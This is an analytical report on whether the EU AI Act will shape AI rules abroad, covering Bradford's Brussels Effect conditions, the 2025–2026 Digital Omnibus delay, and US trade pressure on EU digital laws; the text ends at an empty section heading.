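# How the competitiveness backlash and US pressure threaten the global influence of the EU's AI Act

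## How the AI Act was expected to spread, and what that depends on

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on sellers of AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and puts separate duties on companies that build large general-purpose models. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. European leaders wanted it to have influence outside Europe too. According to Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ursula von der Leyen, about to become head of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and the German chancellor Angela Merkel both called in 2019 for an AI counterpart to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists global leadership in "secure,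 trustworthy and ethical AI" among its aims.

Since 2024, two forces have worked against that ambition: a campaign within Europe that blames regulation for weak economic growth, and US government pressure on EU digital rules. How much either can weaken the Act's influence depends on how EU rules spread abroad.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the standard account in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and developed it in a 2020 book. She argued that the EU can set rules for global commerce without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Companies that want European customers have to meet European standards, and many then find it simplest to meet them everywhere. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their business outside the EU although no law there requires it, and de jure when governments outside the EU pass laws modelled on EU law.

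Privacy is the usual example of both. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. The rest did not offer both, so the spread was partial even here. By 2022, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted rules similar to the GDPR.

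The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. An exporter that has already paid to meet EU rules has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rules, so that domestic rivals bear the same cost. It is less clear how often this happens. Siegmann and Anderljung found the route documented for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. Governments also copy EU law because it makes a convenient template. Bradford (2021) points out in *The European Union in a globalised world* that EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries with fewer legal staff.

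### Bradford's five conditions

Many EU rules never spread beyond Europe. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the original article, sets out five conditions that must all hold for a rule to spread.

For its rules to spread, the EU needs a market that is large relative to a seller's other outlets. Korean and Japanese carmakers, with strong sales in Europe, adapted to the EU's directive on scrapped vehicles, but it hardly affected American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars there. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, with some estimates as high as 22%.

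It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert institutions with the power to punish. The EU has that power in competition law and has used it to impose record fines on Microsoft and Intel. It mostly lacks that power in corporate taxation, because the member states have kept control of it.

Regulatory capacity spreads a country's rules abroad only if the country is also willing to make them strict. A company can usually sell a product that meets the strictest standard in laxer countries too, so companies tend to follow the strictest regulator. Until the 1980s, the United States had the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adjusted to them. Since then, the EU has become the stricter regulator in these areas, and American firms have adjusted to its rules.

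Fourth, the rules must apply to what economists call inelastic targets, meaning those that cannot easily move elsewhere. Shoppers stay in Europe however strictly the EU regulates toys, for example, whereas traders could avoid an EU tax on financial transactions by moving their business to another financial centre.

These four conditions get a company to comply in Europe. Whether it complies elsewhere depends on the fifth, non-divisibility, which means the company must find it too costly or impractical to run one version of a product for the EU and another for everyone else. The reason is often economies of scale. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals rules, wherever it sold the goods. The reason can also be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal collapsed worldwide because two companies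 cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Or it can be technical, as when Google changed its global data practices because it had trouble isolating its European data. DVDs, by contrast, are divisible because region codes let distributors sell different versions in different places. An employer can likewise follow EU rules on working hours in Europe and local terms elsewhere. Bradford adds that technical obstacles may not last, because they give companies a reason to develop products that are easier to divide.

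She also considered what might end the effect. She thought foreign governments could do little, and that sanctions could only imperfectly restrain EU rule-making. She expected the greatest check to come from inside the EU, through political backlash against Brussels. The European campaign against regulation fits that expectation fairly well. American pressure tests her view that foreign governments can do little.

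### What the Act requires, and of whom

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans the most dangerous practices outright, such as social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are either parts of products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices, or systems that serve a listed purpose, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and meet standards of accuracy and security. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from these duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. Below the high-risk level, the Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot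 or looking at a deepfake. It places no new duties on most other AI.

The AI Act has a separate chapter for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These providers must supply technical documentation, as well as information for companies that build on their models, under annexes listed by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

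Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers whose system's output "is used in the Union". So a Texas firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a bank in Madrid has to comply. The Act has a de facto effect beyond this legal duty only when the firm treats applicants in Texas the same way.

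The highest fines, for banned practices, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the compliance firm Legiscope. Under the original timetable, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for the listed high-risk uses, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since delayed both high-risk dates by a year or more.

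### One seller's choice, in invented figures

Siegmann and Anderljung break the de facto effect into two business decisions: whether to stay in the EU and, if so, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too. The example below is an American company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Its figures are invented and are in millions of euros a year.

The company earns 20 in the EU before the 8 it spends complying with the AI Act, so it stays. Outside the EU, it could sell a looser version and save 3, mostly on human oversight and data checks. But maintaining a second version would cost 5 in separate code, testing and staff. That is more than it would save, so the company sells the EU version everywhere, and applicants in Ohio get safeguards that no law in Ohio requires.

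It could also stay in Europe and ignore the Act. Suppose it puts the chance of getting caught at one in two, and the loss in fines and customers at 40. The expected loss is then 20, which wipes out everything it earns in the EU. The table compares the three options by their yearly gain over leaving the EU, and each row after the first changes one starting figure.

| What changes | EU version everywhere | Two versions | No compliance | What customers outside the EU get |
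|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting figures) | 9 | 7 | 0 | EU rules |
| Delay: no penalty until the duties start | 9 | 7 | 20 | The old product |
| Weaker rules: a looser version saves 1 instead of 3 | 11 | 7 | 0 | EU rules, with less in them |
| Doubtful enforcement: chance of getting caught is 1 in 10 | 9 | 7 | 16 | The old product |
| Retaliation: applying EU rules at home loses contracts worth 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 | A looser version |
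| Easier splitting: a second version costs 2 instead of 5 | 9 | 10 | 0 | A looser version |

If the EU delays the Act's requirements, they can't spread to other markets until they take effect. The starting figures then apply again, unless the company has used the delay to make its product easier to split into EU and non-EU versions. In that case, the figures in the bottom row apply.

Weakening the EU's rules makes it more attractive for a company to apply them worldwide, because the company gives up less by doing so, but the rules that spread then require less. For hiring software, there would be nothing left to copy only if the EU took it off the high-risk list altogether.

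Doubt about enforcement does more damage, because the company then stops complying inside the EU too. With these figures, it stops complying once it thinks the chance of getting caught is below about 28%.

Retaliation against the company splits the market and leaves European applicants protected. Retaliation against the EU, such as a tariff on European cars, changes none of the company's figures. It can affect the company's choice only if the EU responds by delaying, weakening or no longer enforcing its own rules.

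The example leaves out reputation. If American employers saw EU compliance as a mark of quality and paid more for it, the higher price would offset some, and perhaps all, of the saving from a looser version. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a good deal would depend on this.

### What analysts forecast in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's 2021 proposal and, judging from how each market worked, tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread. They were most confident about AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, where a few multinationals serve the whole world. They thought a de facto effect was plausible for hiring and worker-management software, but did not expect one for credit scoring or government systems, because those markets are mostly national. They also thought the bans were unlikely to spread. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems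 on the EU market would count as high-risk, so these predictions concerned a fairly small part of the industry.

They also thought the duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were more likely to spread than the rest. The earlier in development a company had to make a change, the more likely it was to apply that change worldwide. A company can easily add a warning label for Europeans alone, but changing a model's basic training just for them would mean maintaining two models from that point on. They therefore expected some large general-purpose models to follow EU rules worldwide, if the final law covered those models and compliance required changes to their basic training.

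They thought the foreign governments most likely to copy the Act were those of countries that trade heavily with the EU. They considered it plausible that China would copy it, though not for the Chinese state's own uses of AI. They thought US federal law was much less likely to follow, and that states such as California were more likely to.

In Brookings' June 2022 study *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected the Act to have less influence abroad. He agreed that its rules for regulated products would spread, because running a second production line for other markets is expensive. But he doubted that the EU would write those rules alone, because the Act leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. These work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments would have a say in the standards.

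Among services, Engler distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn runs a single worldwide network, and its systems for placing job advertisements and suggesting candidates learn from all of it. Separating out a European part would be hard, so he expected the Act to shape the whole network. A developer that builds hiring models to order already makes separate models for different vacancies, languages and regions, so he thought a second version would cost it little. Such a firm might keep logs everywhere once it had written the code for them, but he saw little reason for it to pay for human oversight or careful data checks where nobody required them. He did expect websites around the world to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, a visible but minor change.

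Both forecasts have a large gap because the 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Those duties are now the part of the Act that matters most to the big AI developers, and the only prediction about them is Siegmann and Anderljung's conditional guess.

Any later claim that the Act has lost influence should be judged against these modest expectations. The Brookings study predicted four years ago that American vendors of made-to-order hiring tools could run looser versions at home, so their doing so would not be evidence of a loss. The lack of a similar US federal law is not evidence either, since neither study counted on one. A loss of influence would show up in medical devices and machinery, on worldwide platforms, perhaps in the most advanced models, and in the laws of countries that depend on trade with Europe.

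## The competitiveness argument and the delay of the AI Act

Opponents of regulation in Europe take many of their figures from one report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at Ursula von der Leyen's request. Draghi starts with living standards. Real disposable income per person has grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000, and he attributes the widening gap mainly to Europe's weaker productivity growth.

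Much of his worry was about AI. He estimated that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. American start-ups received 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 17% for Chinese start-ups and 6% for those in the EU, according to ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024).

Regulation is one cause among several in Draghi's account. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists connectivity, computing infrastructure and electronics among the other things he wanted the EU to develop. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, reproduces the passage in *Draghi on Europe*. In it, Draghi objects that many EU laws are precautionary, dictating how companies must operate to prevent harm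 that has not yet happened. His example is the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

Draghi's complaint about the AI Act and the GDPR was more specific than a count of laws and regulators, which doesn't show what any one law costs. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the aims of both laws but warned that their complexity and the overlaps between them could hold back European AI. In remarks that ANSA quotes, he said more bluntly that "we are killing our companies".

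### Does regulation explain the gap?

Bradford thinks digital regulation does not explain Europe's technology gap with the United States. *The False Choice between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) traces the gap to older differences that looser digital rules would not change. European start-ups face different rules and languages in each country, while American ones have a single home market. They also have less access to risk capital, because European capital markets are smaller and split along national lines. Bankruptcy law in much of Europe is harsher, which discourages founders from taking risks. The United States has also been better at attracting skilled immigrants, who founded many of its leading technology companies.

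The investment figures fit her account. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, puts private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 at $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries. The AI Act was in force for only the last five months of that period. Companies could anticipate it from 2021, when the Commission proposed it, but Europe was already well behind by then.

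High energy costs are also a serious handicap for anyone running data centres in Europe, where electricity can cost two to three times as much as in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames underfunding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure. ECIPE, a free-trade think tank, argues in *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough* that the GDPR made European companies less data-driven, but even it expects more from opening up Europe's services markets than from trimming the GDPR or the AI Act.

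The best evidence for those who blame regulation comes from the years after the GDPR took effect. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, collects the findings. Two years after the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than US firms. The number of new apps entering Google's store halved. Large companies with their own data gained market share, while small ones had more trouble complying. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by the free-market think tanks of EPICENTER, extends the argument to EU technology law in general, arguing that it burdens European firms more than their American and Chinese rivals.

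A law can also deter companies before its duties begin. Someone choosing in 2024 where to found a medical AI company had to plan for the rules of 2027. Legal Dive, citing Draghi, reports that of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. But the AI Act did not exist in those years, so it cannot have caused those moves.

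Nobody has measured the effect of the high-risk duties, because they have never applied. The GDPR is an imperfect guide to their effect, since it covers almost every company that holds personal data, whereas the high-risk duties cover only a small share of AI systems. Their total cost to the industry should therefore be smaller, though it could be heavy for a start-up that sells only hiring software. The evidence supports the claim that EU digital rules impose costs on companies, especially small ones, but not the claim that the AI Act explains Europe's lag.

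Even a minor cause of weak competitiveness can be the easiest to act on. Postponing an AI Act deadline takes one short regulation, whereas building a single European capital market means rewriting national laws on tax, insolvency and pensions.

### The campaign for a pause

In July 2025, the heads of a group of European companies (40 according to PYMNTS, about 50 by other counts) asked von der Leyen to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The signatories included ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, the health technology company Philips, and Mistral, a French developer of large language models. Companies that Europe hoped to promote were therefore asking for a delay, as were American companies.

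American companies were lobbying too. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), names Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and X among the companies working against EU digital rules. It cites an estimate by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up more than 33% in two years. That total covers lobbying on every subject, so the AI Act's share is unclear.

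Draghi joined calls to delay the AI Act in September 2025, at a conference marking one year since his report. According to Board Agenda's *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (2025), he called the Act a "source of uncertainty". He proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the EU understood their drawbacks, as Euronews (2025) also reported. He also said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones, and complained that the only changes proposed were easier record-keeping and wider exemptions for smaller firms.

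### How the AI omnibus became law

Two months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. Its case for delay was more practical than Draghi's broad criticism. The standards bodies were late in writing the harmonised standards on which the Act relies. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, a company has to work out for itself how to prove, for example, that its data are good enough.

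The Commission therefore wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other guidance. Once it declared them ready, the duties would start six months later for systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring software, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. Without that declaration, the duties would start on fixed final dates. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that this would delay the duties for systems with a listed purpose by at most 16 months.

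Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped this link and kept only the final dates. That gave companies a deadline they could plan for, but the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). A legal briefing on Mondaq reported that negotiators then failed to reach a deal expected in late April because they disagreed over which regulated products the Act should cover.

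Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The duties for hiring software and the other listed uses would otherwise have begun six days later.

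The table compares the original Act with the Commission's proposal and the text that the European Parliament and Council signed.

| Rule | Original Act | November 2025 proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (listed purposes) | Duties start 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards and guidance are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Duties start 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards and guidance are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
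| Registration of systems with a listed purpose that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider registers them in an EU database | No registration | Registration stays, with less information |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff understand AI well enough | Governments and the Commission encourage training; no duty on companies | Companies must support staff training, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
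| Smaller firms | Simpler paperwork and lower fine limits for small and medium-sized firms | Most of this relief extends to somewhat larger firms | Same extension; more small firms may also run a simplified quality system |

The relief for smaller firms fell well short of what some critics wanted. *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the American think tank ITIF, had called for the EU to extend it to large companies.

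For some products, the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The original Act already had this exemption, but the omnibus moves the cut-off date and makes clear that selling one unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk duties. Much AI software changes too often to stay exempt for long, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

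### What stayed and what changed

The omnibus kept the Act's risk levels, its list of high-risk purposes and the main duties for high-risk systems. It also kept all the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied, so the big developers of those models got no pause in the rules written specifically for them. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot began on schedule in August 2026. Among the transparency rules, only the duty to mark AI-generated content was delayed, and only for systems already on sale, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

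On the same day, two new bans took effect. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Sellers break the law if they design a system to make such material, as with "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs, or if a general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and they have not put reasonable safeguards in place. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. PISM describes the first ban as a response to Grok, the chatbot on X, which had generated non-consensual pornographic images.

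Machinery makers won a larger change. The Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Siegmann and Anderljung thought machinery was one of the most likely routes for the Act to spread abroad. Its requirements can still spread through the machinery law if the Commission copies them faithfully. Under the omnibus, a component that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient also no longer counts as high-risk, unless its failure would endanger someone.

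Meanwhile, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, gained powers. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties until a company cooperates.

The AI part of the digital omnibus passed without the rest. The rest is a separate proposal to amend the GDPR and cybersecurity law and to merge several data laws into one, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The Commission also plans to finish a wider review of its digital laws, which it calls a fitness check, in early 2027.

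### Three readings of the delay

Whether the delay weakens the EU as a rule-setter depends on how strict the rules are and whether the EU has the regulatory capacity to enforce them, which are two of Bradford's conditions.

The European Parliament and Council defend the delay as a practical fix. In the preamble, they say late standards and slow preparation by national governments have made compliance more expensive than expected. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) cites a trade body for testing companies, which said many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that will enforce the Act. Until those authorities exist, nobody can approve the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems.

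In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who helped Parliament negotiate the Act, considers the missing authorities a bigger problem than the missing standards, because companies can prove compliance without standards but the law cannot work without an enforcer. On this view, the EU delayed the Act to build the capacity it lacked, and its rules stayed as strict as before. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the November proposal did not change the Act's categories or substantive duties. The final text is slightly looser because of changes to the rules on AI literacy and product parts, but the core duties for a hiring or credit-scoring system are the same.

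In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She objects to the Act's design. One set of standards has to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may mean little in another. A medical AI system may need checks under several EU laws, and few testing bodies can carry out all of them. The sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, protect the companies from fines but not from liability for harm. Companies that find all this confusing in 2026 may still be just as confused in December 2027.

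Raposo thinks that rules this complicated favour companies with plenty of lawyers and protect people unevenly, but she does not want weaker protection. If she is right, the Act is strict on paper but the EU can't apply it consistently. The omnibus does more about this than her word "cosmetic" suggests. Testing bodies can apply once for approval under several laws, and the Commission can waive duties that duplicate equally protective product rules. But the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which ones, and Raposo is right that simpler procedures won't help much if there are too few qualified testers.

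PISM sees the revision of the AI Act as a retreat and blames much of it on American pressure. The EU wrote one of the world's first broad AI laws, then revised it without a full impact assessment and before its most important duties had applied. PISM argues that this deprives European companies of the stable rules they had prepared for, mainly benefits large American providers, and leaves the United States and China freer to set global norms.

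Some of these claims overstate what the regulation changes. The omnibus leaves in place the duty of high-risk providers to deal with bias, although PISM claims that this duty is now weaker. It changes who may use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to look for bias. It is also doubtful that American companies gained most. They benefit from the high-risk delay wherever they sell such systems, but the omnibus gave no such relief to their general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more power over the systems they build on those models.

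PISM's argument about credibility is stronger, because one postponement makes a second easier to imagine. The EU set fixed dates to prevent that doubt. If standards or national authorities are still not in place in December 2027, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or postpone again, and a second postponement would be much harder to justify as a practical fix.

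## US pressure on the EU and on countries that might copy it

On 11 February 2025, nine days after the AI Act's first bans took effect, US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". He called foreign rules on American technology companies "a terrible mistake" for both the United States and the countries that made them. The American and British governments refused to sign the summit's joint statement, as Velliet recounts in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri.

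Two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), have angered American officials more than the AI Act has. The DSA sets out how online platforms must deal with illegal content, and the DMA limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. Most of the evidence on US pressure comes from disputes over these two laws, so it is only indirect evidence about the AI Act.

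### The American case

US officials argue that regulation slows innovation and so puts the United States at a disadvantage in its competition with China. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead. On this view, EU rules slow an American developer's work outside the EU too if it applies them worldwide.

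US critics also argue that the rules fall mainly on American companies. The DMA applies only to platforms above certain size thresholds, and nearly all the platforms it covers are American. ITIF (2026) claims that governments choose such thresholds to catch "a handful of American firms" while often sparing domestic and Chinese rivals, and counts more than 100 policies of this kind across dozens of countries. Barack Obama made a similar complaint in 2015, when he said that Europe's treatment of Google and Facebook was sometimes disguised protectionism.

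Velliet replies that the thresholds apply to companies because of their size, and that the biggest happen to be American. She adds that in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding under the DSA against TikTok, which did not originate in the US. Both sides can be right, since a rule can formally treat all companies alike and still fall almost entirely on one country's firms.

The AI Act fits this complaint less well. Its duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system does, so a small Spanish seller of hiring software has the same duties as a large American one, apart from some relief for small companies. The extra duties for the most advanced general-purpose models fit the complaint better, because they depend on computing power and most of the leading developers are American.

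The third objection is about who governs American companies. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, called European digital rules "a fundamental attack on our sovereignty". Republicans in Congress say the DSA leads platforms to change what they allow worldwide, so that European officials end up limiting what Americans can say to each other. Velliet answers that the DSA applies only to services offered to users in the EU. The law doesn't require companies to change their practices elsewhere, but the law firm Steptoe observes that a market of 450 million consumers pushes large technology companies to align their practices worldwide with EU standards. This is Bradford's de facto effect, and the American objection is that it subjects people to rules they had no vote on.

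The US has a stronger argument against foreign control than against regulation itself, because its own government pursues competition cases against large technology companies. In Paris, Vance also warned against letting "massive players" dominate AI and use it to censor people.

### Demands and threats since 2025

Donald Trump's memorandum of February 2025 told the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of trade policy, to consider investigating countries that tax digital services, such as France, Italy and Spain. An accompanying fact sheet announced scrutiny of the DMA too, according to Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*

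Six months later, the two sides eased their dispute with a joint statement on 21 August 2025. In it, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and ruled out network usage fees, which telecoms operators want to charge services that send them heavy traffic. The Commission kept the DSA and DMA out of the negotiations.

Trump broke the truce within a week, threatening on 26 August to impose tariffs on countries whose taxes or rules hit American technology companies and to limit exports of advanced chips. Euronews reported that this threat alarmed Brussels more than earlier ones because the trade deal was already done. Losing access to Nvidia or AMD chips would hurt European AI developers far more directly than a tariff on steel. The US Commerce Department separately considered requiring its approval for AI chip sales worldwide, but it appears to have suspended that plan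 in March 2026.

On 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower the 50% US tariffs on steel and aluminum if the EU rolled back its technology rules. He also wanted the EU to settle outstanding cases against Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

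Neither side had changed its position much a year later. In April 2026, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered a "digital dialogue" but no change to legislation, Euronews reported. In October, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quotes, the Commission told EU governments that the Americans had repeated their warning that tariffs on steel and a range of other goods would stay unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA.

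On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the others worked for organisations that combat disinformation and online hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of belonging to a "global censorship industrial complex" and said he would bar more people if others did not change course. His complaint was about online speech, not AI safety, but the bans showed European officials that enforcing a digital law could have consequences for them personally.

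### The Section 301 investigation

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Trump has relied on it more since the Supreme Court struck down his broadest tariffs, as DW explains.

On 24 July 2026, the day after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, Trump announced an investigation of EU fines on American technology companies. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. Three days earlier, 25 members of Congress had asked for an investigation of the DMA and DSA, as Stanciuc reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026).

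On 27 July, the USTR had yet to take the formal steps for the announced investigation, and its scope was undefined, according to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026). Trump described the investigation as covering fines, none of which the Commission had imposed under the AI Act. Supporters of an investigation also had the DMA in mind. Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) make the legal case against that law in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, though they prefer a negotiated solution and treat retaliation as a last resort.

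The tariffs that the US government proposed in November 2026 came from a separate set of Section 301 investigations. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) lists China, India and Japan among the other targets. The investigations began in March and concern countries that build more factory capacity than demand justifies, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). They do not cover digital rules, but a future negotiator could still offer tariff relief in exchange for changes to those rules, as Lutnick did with the steel tariffs, which were also unrelated to digital rules.

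### How much of the pressure concerned the AI Act

Velliet and data analysts studied posts on X from January 2025 to 10 February 2026 in which members of Congress and US government officials criticised European digital rules. More than 60% of the posts raised censorship or free speech, which are mainly complaints about the DSA. In December 2025, when the Commission fined X, officials posted four times as much as in an average month.

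The count covers only what officials said in public, and they may have asked for other things in private. Velliet lists the AI Act among the European laws the US government opposes. She also finds that most American technology companies care less about the DSA than about the DMA, the GDPR and the AI Act, because those three laws cost them more. Meta and X strongly oppose the DSA as well. Company lobbying may therefore have put more pressure on the AI Act than the public quarrel over censorship suggests.

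Among the US tariff demands, Lutnick's call to roll back technology rules was broad enough to include the AI Act, but the October 2026 warning was about the Digital Markets Act.

### How far the EU gave way

The Commission kept fining American companies, and each fine drew a response.

| Fine | Law | American response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million | DMA | A US official called the fines "economic extortion" |
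| September 2025: Google €2.95 billion | Competition law | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation |
| December 2025: X €120 million | DSA | The USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies; the entry bans followed |
| July 2026: Google €890 million | DMA | Trump announced a Section 301 investigation |

These fines come to about €4.7 billion, so American threats did not stop enforcement, but the threats seem to have affected its timing. The Commission held back the Apple and Meta fines as trade talks were about to begin. In September 2025, Šefčovič stepped in to delay the announcement of the Google fine, against Ribera's advice. The table leaves out any cases that the Commission quietly dropped or never opened, so the threats' full effect may be larger.

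Delays like these matter more for the AI Act than the size of the fines, because companies now know that a trade commissioner can postpone a penalty. The Commission also enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the same conflict between trade and enforcement could arise there.

Pressure worked better on some national governments and on laws that did not yet exist. France gave up a planned increase in its digital services tax after threats from Washington. French wine and spirits producers, fearing retaliatory tariffs, also campaigned against the increase. Poland's president repeated American arguments about censorship when he vetoed the law that would have put the Digital Services Act into effect there. In January 2026, the Commission's cybersecurity proposal also omitted a safeguard meant to shield cloud services from foreign governments' legal reach. France had wanted the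 safeguard, and American companies and officials had opposed it.

It is harder to establish whether the US government caused the AI omnibus. PISM blames American pressure for much of it, and the timing is suggestive, since the EU made its promise about digital trade barriers in August and proposed the omnibus in November. But Velliet finds the weight of US influence and of Europe's own priorities "hard to untangle", because Draghi and dozens of European chief executives also wanted a pause.

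The contents of the omnibus suggest that the delay was due more to problems within Europe than to American pressure. A concession to Washington would probably have eased the duties on general-purpose models, which the omnibus left in place. Late standards and missing national authorities were also reason enough for a delay. American pressure may have made European politicians more willing to accept one, but nobody has shown that the delay depended on it.

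The omnibus failed as a concession to the US. *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), recounts that EU representatives presented it to the Americans on 24 November, and that Lutnick dismissed it and demanded changes to the DMA and DSA instead. ECFR argues that concessions invite more demands. By presenting deregulation as the solution to weak innovation, the Commission accepted the American view that regulation is the problem, which made its remaining rules harder to defend. ECFR would still simplify overlapping rules, but alongside firmer enforcement and a willingness to use the EU's legal tools against economic coercion.

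The record supports only half of this argument. Concessions did not bring relief in August or November 2025. But the US also escalated after acts of defiance, including the fines on X and Google, so it is not clear that firmness would have brought fewer threats. Firmness would, however, have preserved the credibility of the rules, which Velliet also considers a reason not to give way.

### Trade deals with other countries

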